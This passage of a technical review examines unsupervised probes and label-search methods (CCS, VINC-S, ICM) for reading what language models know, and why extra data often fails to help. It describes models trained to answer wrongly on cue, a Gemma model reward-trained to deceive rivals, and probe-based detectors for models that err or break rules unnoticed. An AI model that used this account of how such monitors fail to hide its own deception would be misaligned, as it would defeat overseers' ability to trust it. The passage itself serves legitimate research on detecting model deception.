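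A stricter rule works better. If it flags 30% of malicious sequences and only 0.3% of safe ones, it picks out a balanced set of about 30 of each. But that is only 60 examples, and a collection of 1,000 would yield only six. A large collection therefore helps by leaving enough examples after strict filtering. However, the safe sequences in the filtered set are the ones the model is most likely to mistake for malicious ones, so the probe would have to tell the two kinds apart where the model distinguishes them least well. Canavan and colleagues warn that rebalancing could also run into the other problems they studied, since rough labels may follow a competing feature.

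### Questions without an answer

A probe should give confident scores to questions the model can answer and intermediate scores to those it can't. To test whether probes do this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each opinion into a question and answer without factual claims, so that neither "true" nor "false" would be correct. All these tests used the 70B model.

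They measured confidence by how much of the variation in scores comes from the maths. If G is the set of maths scores, P the set of political scores, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages, then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets. Three invented cases show how the measure behaves.

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
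|---|---|---|
| Half at 3, half at −3 | Average 0, variance 1 | 90% |
| Half at 3, half at −3 | Half at 3, half at −3 | 50% |
| Average 3, variance 1 | Average −3, variance 1 | 5% |

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the two sets of scores have the same average, a value below 60% means the political scores are more than 80% as widely spread as the maths scores. A user who saw only the scores would have little reason to trust the maths answers more than the political ones.

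Canavan and colleagues found that bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths well but treated all the liberal answers as correct. CCS instead learned to tell maths from politics, as in the last row of the table. The subject of a question played the same role as "Banana" and "Shed" in the experiments with planted words. A supervised probe trained with targets of 0.5 for political opinions did well, so the activations contained the information needed to treat the two kinds of question differently.

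This failure complicates the case for collecting varied data. Combining datasets can dilute a competing feature that is present in only some of them, but the difference between the datasets then becomes a new feature that splits the examples. Burns and colleagues avoided most of this problem in their pooled training because they subtracted the averages separately for each wording, and each wording belonged to a single dataset. The same could be done with maths and politics, which are easy to tell apart. In a large collection from actual use, the groups may be harder to identify.

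Separating the groups wouldn't remove the overconfidence, because the CCS loss penalises uncertainty. A probe that gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to a pair has a loss of 0.25 on that pair. If half the training questions have no answer, a probe that properly gives 0.5 and 0.5 on those has an average loss of at least 0.125, even if it is perfect on the rest. A probe that also divides the political opinions confidently into liberal and conservative can have a loss close to zero. Adding more questions in the same proportions doesn't change this comparison.

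Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem in probes trained with labels. They wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for calling true or false. Ordinary probes, which choose only between "true" and "false", often labelled these statements with confidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained separate classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither" on 16 open models and combined them into one three-way probe. They found that the models represent "neither" with a separate signal.

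They also found that truth and falsehood are not exact opposites in the activations, although CCS assumes that the two texts in a pair should receive opposite scores. Their method needs labelled examples of all three kinds, so it doesn't show how an unsupervised probe could find the third signal.

### Ensembles and mixed training

Canavan and colleagues also tested two ideas for overcoming these problems. The first is that truth might be among the next most salient features even if it isn't the most salient one. They therefore combined 128 or 256 directions, which were either random probes or principal components, and tried two ways of weighting them.

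Consensus weighting adds the directions one at a time. A new direction gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and −1 if it doesn't, so that directions with opposite signs don't cancel out. This needs no labels, but it still favours salient features. If the ensemble currently points along v, the random directions that agree with it point, on average, roughly along Cv, where C is the covariance matrix of the differences. Multiplying by C strengthens the components of v along which the differences vary most, so the ensemble drifts towards the features with the highest variance.

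The other scheme weights each direction by its AUROC on the labelled number comparisons, using a formula that strongly favours the best ones. The weight is proportional to

exp[(AUROC − 0.5)/0.1]

A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. This weighting can select truth over a more salient feature if number comparisons and the hard task share a truth direction.

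The second idea is to train a single probe with both the CCS loss on the unlabelled hard examples and a supervised loss on the labelled easy ones. The hard examples should lead the probe to features that matter for the task, and the easy labels should rule out features unrelated to truth.

Neither idea worked reliably. On LIAR, where every other method failed, ensembles of principal components tracked facts better than they tracked political leaning, but they did not solve a similar problem on Civil Comments. Rescaling the directions so that each contributed equally to the variance made the ensembles worse on the maths problems with a professor's opinion. In preliminary tests on those problems, adding more kinds of easy labelled data made little difference to the easy-to-hard probe.

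Easy labels may fail to exclude a competing feature such as political leaning. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so their activations hardly vary along that direction, and a probe can put any weight on it without changing its answers about numbers. The supervised loss therefore has no effect on that weight. The CCS loss sets it instead, using political statements, where leaning is prominent. Labels can help only if some of them come from examples in which truth and the competing feature disagree.

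Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the language model, or models that deliberately interfere with attempts to read their knowledge. They also acknowledge that mixing school maths with political opinion is not very realistic, and that the sharp difference between the two made it easy for some methods to sort examples by source.

### Prompts that mislead the model

Unsupervised probes are most useful when the model's own answers are wrong, so several studies have created that situation on purpose. Burns and colleagues preceded each test question with other questions and absurd answers, which claimed that people in the United States live for 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped a model would imitate the bad answers while its activations still contained the right ones. The table shows accuracy (%) without and with the added questions and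 answers, for models from 2022 and earlier.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 |

The text clearly misled only UnifiedQA, whose direct answers became 9.5 points less accurate while CCS became slightly more accurate. On DeBERTa, the text reduced the accuracy of CCS more than that of the direct answers.

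In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the model may have been confused by an unfamiliar format rather than imitating falsehoods. On the film reviews, the original prefix made many irrelevant words and numbers more likely as the next token, which could fit either explanation. The experiment therefore shows that CCS can work when a model's output is disrupted, but it provides less evidence about whether CCS works when a model gives false answers while representing the truth.

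The result also depends on which part of the network the activations come from. The table's CCS figures for UnifiedQA use encoder activations. With decoder activations, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the direct answers did.

In another test, Burns and colleagues made the output uninformative without misleading the model. They used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words and put "positive" or "negative" before the review instead of after it. The model's output at the last token was 71.6% accurate, while CCS on the activations was 93.7% accurate.

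### Models trained to err on cue

The "quirky" models that Mallen and colleagues trained are a more controlled case. They answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make a particular mistake when "Bob" appears. In the addition problems, for instance, the mistake is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. There are 96 of these models, one for each pairing of 12 datasets with eight base models. The base models have up to 12 billion parameters and all date from 2023 or earlier.

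The main test trains probes on Alice's easy questions and applies them to Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which people can check only simple answers and the model is wrong about the difficult ones. The score is the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, 0.53 on average, is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The table gives the averages.

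| Method | Alice's questions to Bob's | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | All questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs (supervised) | 89% | 75% | – |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| Principal component method | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The unsupervised probes recovered more than half of the gap, so they were detecting something other than Bob's answers. But the supervised probe did better, and it needed labels only for Alice's questions, the ones people can check.

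The last column is the most direct test of whether more data helps. Unlike a supervised probe, an unsupervised one can also train where there are no labels, here on Bob's questions and on the hard ones. This is supposed to be its main advantage, but using all the data reduced the recovered gap from 54% to 15% for CCS and to 36% for the principal component method. The AUROC of CCS fell from about 0.71 to 0.58. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

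Mallen and colleagues don't establish why the additional data hurt. One likely reason is that on Alice's questions the correct answer is always the one the model is about to give, so a probe that mixes the two still does well. Once Bob's questions are included, the correct answer and the model's answer become two different features that both satisfy the loss, and a probe could also split the data by name. The truth signal is probably also weaker on hard questions. They used at most 4,000 training examples per dataset, so the data changed more in kind than in amount.

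Varied wording caused an even larger drop. On Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues replaced the single question format with a mixture of ten or more. When the probes trained on Alice's easy questions, the share recovered by CCS fell from 67% to −1%, and the share recovered by the principal component method fell from 59% to 6%. The supervised probe in the table fell only from 87% to 83%. When the same varied text was put inside a standard frame that always ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered 52% and the principal component method 64%.

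Training on all the data also did less harm with the standard frame. CCS recovered 39% of the gap and the principal component method 67%, compared with 23% and 35% for the single format. Varied content seems to be much less of a problem if every text has the same ending, which is where the probe reads the activations.

With contrast pairs, the probes read the activations at the answer itself, but Mallen and colleagues had trained the models only to produce an answer, not to process text that already contained one. The unsupervised scores might be higher or lower on a model trained on such text.

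### Where the truth remains readable

The layer a probe read also mattered in the quirky models. Supervised probes usually worked on middle layers, but on later layers they sometimes gave the model's answer to Bob's questions instead of the correct one. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's AUROC, measured on the kind of data it was trained on, exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin.

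*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports an extreme version of this switch in Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 Google model. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and reward training taught the model to give an ally the correct value and a rival the opposite one. In the test, the trained model gave the false answer on every rival trial. A supervised probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the last layer, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A new probe trained on labelled trials of both kinds scored 1.000.

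The second probe also had about twice as many training examples (700 instead of 350), but too little data wouldn't produce an almost perfect reversal, since it normally pushes a score towards 0.5. In the ally trials, the true value is always the answer the model should give, so adding more of them, with or without labels, wouldn't separate the two. In earlier layers, the probe trained only on ally trials also reached 1.000 in the models where it reversed in later layers, which fits the results from UnifiedQA and the quirky models. However, the prompt states the value, so these probes may only be reading a copy of the input, which is easier than reading a fact the model has to work out.

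### Failures that nobody notices

Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised probe may fail in actual use without any sign of it. Their example is a probe meant to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss. Nobody has a test set of such cases, so the probe's developers would have to rely on benchmarks like GSM8K, where the methods do well, and might learn of the problem only after serious harm.

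The checks that need no labels would not have caught most of the failures above. A probe that sorts political statements by party can be consistent, confident and stable from one training run to the next. Researchers also use labels to choose the sign and the layer, which improves published scores. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* shows that CCS's accuracy varies considerably between layers.

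In the quirky models, Mallen and colleagues found that AUROC on Alice's easy questions predicted AUROC on Bob's hard ones well for CCS and the principal component method. A user with labels for some easy questions could therefore discard probes that do badly on them. This check was less reliable for supervised probes, some of which did well on Alice's questions and then followed Bob's mistakes. It also requires easy and hard questions to share their competing features, which they did not for number comparisons and political statements.

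The other warning comes from looking for unusual activations instead of wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions and computed their average μ and covariance matrix Σ. They then measured how far the outputs x for a new question lay from that average:

√[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90 for CCS probes, 0.91 for the principal component method and up to 0.95 for supervised probes. The detector was built without examples of Bob's behaviour. It was weakest on three datasets where the models had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that it was responding to the change in behaviour and not only to the name "Bob".

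Such a detector can't supply the right answer, and it needs a reference set on which people trust the model, but it makes straightforward use of additional data. For a model with 32 layers, Σ has only 528 distinct entries, so a few thousand trusted examples are enough to estimate it fairly precisely.

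## Trials of methods that add constraints or labels

When truth and a competing feature fit the training objective equally well, more examples of the same kind don't help distinguish them. Several groups have therefore changed the objective or given the method extra information. Each change rules out some competing features but not others.

### Agreement across wordings

A true statement stays true when somebody rephrases it. EleutherAI built this into VINC-S, an extension of the principal component method. It takes several wordings of each question and rates a direction by a weighted sum of four quantities:

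- Variance: how widely the questions spread along the direction, after averaging each question's wordings.
- Invariance: how closely the wordings of one question agree.
- Negative covariance: how consistently the "Yes" text scores low when the "No" text scores high.
- Supervision: how far apart the averages of true and false statements lie, if some labels are available.

The best direction is again the top eigenvector of a matrix. When all the weight is on negative covariance, the method reduces to Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalue method, applied to the averages over wordings.

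Suppose three wordings of the "Yes" text about cats lie at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 along the truth direction, and at −3, 0 and 3 along a direction that tracks the length of the wording. The variance within the question is about 0.007 for truth and 6 for length, so the invariance term heavily penalizes the length direction. But Alice's opinion of a film is the same however the question is worded, so the term doesn't penalize a direction that tracks her opinion. More questions or wordings would make the estimates of these variances more precise, but the term still wouldn't penalize that direction.

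EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the quirky models, training on Alice's easy questions and testing on Bob's hard ones. The best settings had an AUROC of 0.648 averaged over all layers, compared with 0.63 for the supervision term alone and 0.611 for the principal component method. Negative covariance, the term that expresses the logic of negation, made the results worse, and the best settings all gave it no weight. They all used variance, which EleutherAI had suspected was too unprincipled to be useful. The group calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

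The labels may have added little because they all came from Alice's questions, which can't distinguish the correct answer from the one the model is about to give. The invariance term may also have had little effect because EleutherAI had already erased linear information about which wording each text used. Laurito and colleagues include the version without labels in CCS-Lib as a faster alternative to CCS.

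### Separating truth from negation

Probes trained on plain sentences often fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions instead of one. They approximate the activations of a statement as

μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average for the statement's topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

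A probe that takes the difference between true and false plain statements learns t_G + t_P. True and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P, so the probe separates them in proportion to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe ranks negated statements backwards, as Poulis and colleagues found in early layers. If the two are equally long, the probe is near chance. When a share q of the training statements is plain, the probe learns t_G + (2q − 1)t_P, which depends on the mixture of statements but not on their number. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, with lengths of 1 for t_G and 1.2 for t_P. The separation on negated statements is then −0.44 with only plain statements, −0.15 with 90% plain ones, 0.14 with 80% and 1 with an even mixture. Adding more plain statements would therefore reduce the separation unless negated ones were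 added too.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from labelled statements on six topics. With Llama 3 8B (2024), they held out one topic at a time and found that t_G classified both plain and negated statements accurately. Their full classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate at detecting lies that models told in more realistic scenarios. It did about as well as logistic regression on new topics, where both did better than CCS, and much better than logistic regression on new kinds of statement.

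Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's training algorithm for the classifier requires a truth label and a polarity label for every statement. Truth labels are in shorter supply than polarity labels, which anyone can assign by checking a sentence for the word "not".

Contrast pairs can supply part of the same information. If a pair consists of a true plain statement and its negation, the two texts lie at t_G + t_P and −t_G + t_P, relative to the topic's average. Their difference is 2t_G, or −2t_G if the plain statement is false. The polarity-sensitive part, t_P, cancels either way, so a method that uses only differences needs no labels to remove it. This fits the success of Marks and Tegmark's CCS probes on such pairs. Using such pairs isn't sufficient, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann used the same kind and their probes still failed, most clearly the ones with a hidden layer.

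### Checking for contradictions

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* also uses opposite statements, but it leaves the training of the CCS probe unchanged and adds a check afterwards. The check compares a harmless statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", with a harmful one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". Adding "Yes" and "No" to each gives four texts, and the probe gives each text a probability. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the probabilities for the harmless statement and h⁺ and h⁻ those for the harmful one, the contradiction index is

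s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

This measure is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. It is about 0.17 for s⁺ = 0.92, s⁻ = 0.08, h⁺ = 0.11 and h⁻ = 0.89. If the probe gives 0.85 and 0.88 to the two "Yes" texts and 0.15 and 0.12 to the corresponding "No" texts, it is about 0.77. A second measure, polar consistency, compares s⁺ with h⁻ and s⁻ with h⁺. It is zero when both pairs match and negative when the statement the probe prefers changes with the added word.

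The paper applies the check to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, it replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322. Switching between negated and rephrased pairs changed the two measures by only 0.030 and 0.073. The paper concludes that the measures reflect how the models represent meaning rather than surface patterns.

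The control shows that the probes respond to "not", but a probe that tracks only "not" would also pass the check. Suppose a probe calls every plain statement true and every negated one false, as some of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did. For a plain harmless statement and its negation, the probabilities are s⁺ = 1, s⁻ = 0, h⁺ = 0 and h⁻ = 1. Both measures are then zero, the ideal value. Adding pairs would not reveal the problem, because every pair gives the same perfect result.

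A probe that detects the word "not" would be only about 53% accurate on the paper's negated dataset, because "not" appears in about half of the harmful statements and half of the harmless ones. The main comparison leaves out layers where accuracy is below 62.5%, which excludes probes like this one but requires labels showing which statements are harmful. A probe that tracks how offensive a statement sounds would pass both the check and the accuracy threshold.

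### Removing what the instruction changes

A user can also collect information about a competing feature by changing the instruction while keeping the question and answer fixed. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, use this to find and remove directions that depend on how the model must express its judgement. They start with an ordinary supervised probe, the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers when the prompt asks "Is the proposed answer correct?" Then they proceed as follows:

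1. Show the model the same question and proposed answer under several instructions, such as answering "Yes" or "No", "True" or "False", or "A" or "B". For other tasks, also ask the question in a plain and a negated form.
2. For each input, subtract the activations under one instruction from those under another.
3. Subtract the average difference for each pair of instructions, stack all the differences, and find the perpendicular directions along which they vary most.
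4. Repeat the search on two halves of the data and keep only as many directions as both halves agree on. The median was eight.
5. Remove the part of the probe that lies along these directions.

A two-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose correctness moves the activations by 1 along one axis, and preparing to say "Yes" moves them by 1.5 along another. Under the ordinary question, a correct answer lies at (1, 1.5) and an incorrect one at (−1, −1.5), so the supervised probe points along (1, 1.5). Under "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the model prepares to say "No" when the answer is correct, which puts the correct answer at (1, −1.5). The probe gives it a score of 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, which has the wrong sign.

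The difference between the two instructions is (0, 3) for the correct answer and (0, −3) for the incorrect one. Correctness cancels out, so the differences vary only along the second axis. Removing that axis from the probe leaves (1, 0), which classifies both answers correctly under either instruction.

Jang and colleagues tested this on models from 2024 or earlier with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average AUROC for judging whether an answer is correct. The method found the directions without using any of these four instructions.

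| Instruction | Supervised probe | After removal | Probe trained on this instruction | Model's own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated question | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| Correct answers get "No" | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
| Correct answers get "False" | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| Correct answers get 0 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |

When the question was negated, removal also raised the AUROC from 0.504 to 0.827 for judging whether one text follows from another, and from 0.480 to 0.891 for judging whether a response is safe.

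The search for the directions uses no labels, but these results depend on a probe fitted to correct labels. Jang and colleagues also fitted probes to the model's own "Yes" and "No" answers. Under the negated question, these probes predicted the model's answers to the plain question with a median AUROC of 0.354 before the directions were removed and 0.925 afterwards. They need no correct labels, but they recover the model's answers, including any that repeat a misconception.

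The method can remove only features that change with the instruction. Alice's opinion or a statement's political leaning is the same under every instruction, so it cancels out in step 2, as truth does, and stays in the probe. The method could also remove truth if a new instruction changed the model's judgement. To check this, Jang and colleagues kept only pairs on which the model expressed the same judgement both times. The median AUROC under the negated question was still 0.784, compared with 0.805 using all pairs.

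The kind of comparison mattered more than the number of kinds used. Comparing answer formats raised the average AUROC under the negated question only to 0.733, while comparing plain and negated questions from other tasks raised it to 0.801, and using both raised it to 0.802. Removing the directions of greatest variance instead made the probe worse, so salience alone was a poor guide to which directions to remove.

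Jang and colleagues used 400 inputs for each combination of model and dataset in these comparisons and did not vary that number. More inputs should make the estimated directions more precise and let weaker directions pass the agreement test in step 4. Reading an earlier layer may be simpler, because the supervised probe halfway through the network scored 0.783 under the negated question with nothing removed.

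*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage over CCS with another method for extracting knowledge from activations. The method uses the correct answer as an input to select and check features, so the result isn't evidence about what a user can do without labels.

### Searching for labels instead of a direction

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the method that *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces, doesn't look for a direction in the activations. It searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. For each example, the model sees all the other examples with their current labels and gives a probability to this one's label. The score of the whole set is

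α × (sum of the log probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is 4 ln 0.9 ≈ −0.42. If it gives each only 0.6, the sum is about −2.04. The contradiction count is needed because giving every example the same label also makes the labels easy to predict. It uses simple rules, such as that two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right.

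Trying every set of labels is impossible, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others. The search may return to examples it has already labelled.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
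4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by an amount D, keep it with probability exp(−D/T).

The number T starts at 10 and falls during the search, so the method can escape a bad start and later becomes less likely to keep changes that lower the score. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at first and about a 21% chance after 1,000 steps. Afterwards, the researchers fine-tune the language model on the labels.

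The table adds two comparisons to the CCS and ICM accuracies (%) given earlier. These tests used 2,048 to 2,560 training examples and Llama models from 2024.

| Benchmark | Prompting without examples | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67 | 77 | 78 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63 | 91 | 92 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53 | 68 | 66 |

The last column uses the benchmarks' correct labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and crowdworkers' judgements for Alpaca. ICM was also 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people.

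CCS fits one direction at one layer while ICM retrains the language model, so the gap between them doesn't show that ICM has the better objective. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported that a linear probe based on the idea of mutually predictable labels did about as well as CCS on a few datasets. They think this is because, for a probe, both objectives reward a wide separation between the two groups.

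ICM rules out labels with no pattern that the model can pick up, but it can't identify which of several patterns the user wants. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* demonstrates this with pairs of poems where exactly one mentions the sun. That poem is always the "correct" answer, but the prompt asks only which poem is better. ICM did no better than guessing. The rule has no exceptions, but it is unrelated to what the model associates with good poetry.

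A salient competing feature could cause the opposite problem, and more data would then make ICM favor the wrong labels more strongly. Suppose the model can predict labels that follow Alice's opinion with 99% confidence, because her opinion is in the text, and labels that follow the truth with only 90%. The labels that follow her opinion then score about 0.095 higher in log probability per example, which adds up to 1.9 over 20 examples and about 190 over 2,000. The two sets of labels may be equally free of contradictions.

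Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all of them together. ICM optimises a variant of this quantity, and bootstrapping, in which a model learns from its own earlier labels, approximates it. In their analysis, a learner has N labelled examples and unlimited unlabelled ones. It chooses answers by their accuracy on the labelled examples minus a penalty:

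√[(−2 log₂P + log₂e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

P is the probability of the whole set of answers before the learner sees any labels, and δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. If log₂P is −100 and δ is 0.05, the penalty is 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.10 with 10,000. More unlabelled examples can't improve this guarantee, because it already assumes an unlimited supply of them.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the best source for P is the distribution closest to the process that generates the right answers, and argue that a pretrained model is the closest available. That is plausible for school maths, but for questions such as the one about the broken mirror, a model trained on human text may give the misconception a higher probability than the truth. Coherence would then favour the misconception.

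### Simpler methods and larger datasets

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also reports the most encouraging result on the effect of adding unlabelled examples. Its reward models, which pick the better of two responses, were trained with a version of ICM that uses fine-tuning instead of long prompts. As the number of unlabelled pairs increased from 512 to 5,000, the average score on RewardBench, a test of such judgements, rose from 0.63 to 0.69 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

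More pairs could have helped by making the labels more accurate or by giving the reward model more to learn from, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Even with 5,000 pairs, human labels were better on average than ICM's for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two of the hardest test sets, most reward models were near chance, while the Claude 4 Sonnet one trained on 5,000 human labels scored 0.66. Wen, Ankner and colleagues add in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that a person still has to describe the task.

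Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much of ICM's success simpler methods could reproduce. One method puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one percentage point of its score with correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, accuracy reached at most about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with correct ones. Another method has the model produce labels without any examples, removes the contradictions and fine-tunes on the result. This almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels on both benchmarks, so a high score on them doesn't require ICM's search.

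TruthfulQA was harder for the simple methods, but the ICM result there may be inflated. The rule for contradictions groups responses that share the same correct label, and forming those groups requires the answer key. For example, a group may contain several false answers to one question. If the model labels one of them wrong with high confidence, the rule makes it label the others wrong too. CCS received no such groups, which may explain part of its 28-point deficit on TruthfulQA.

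Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples, and someone without the correct labels wouldn't have known when to stop.

GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many labelled examples as the original ICM experiments used, which allowed a direct test of whether more data helps. With the larger training sets, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes over the data when the model kept relabelling the examples during training. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse, but the larger sets then brought no improvement over the small ones.

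One likely reason is that each correct label can fix a mistake by the model, whereas the model's own labels repeat its mistakes on similar questions. The datasets were also favourable because they were roughly balanced and had no competing feature known to be more salient than the truth. When Canavan and colleagues removed these advantages, none of the techniques they tried was reliable, including ensembles and probes that also learned from easy labelled questions.

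Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM on the larger sets. At each step, the original form of ICM reruns the model on every example labelled so far, so labelling n examples takes at least about n²/2 runs. That is roughly 33,000 runs for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560.
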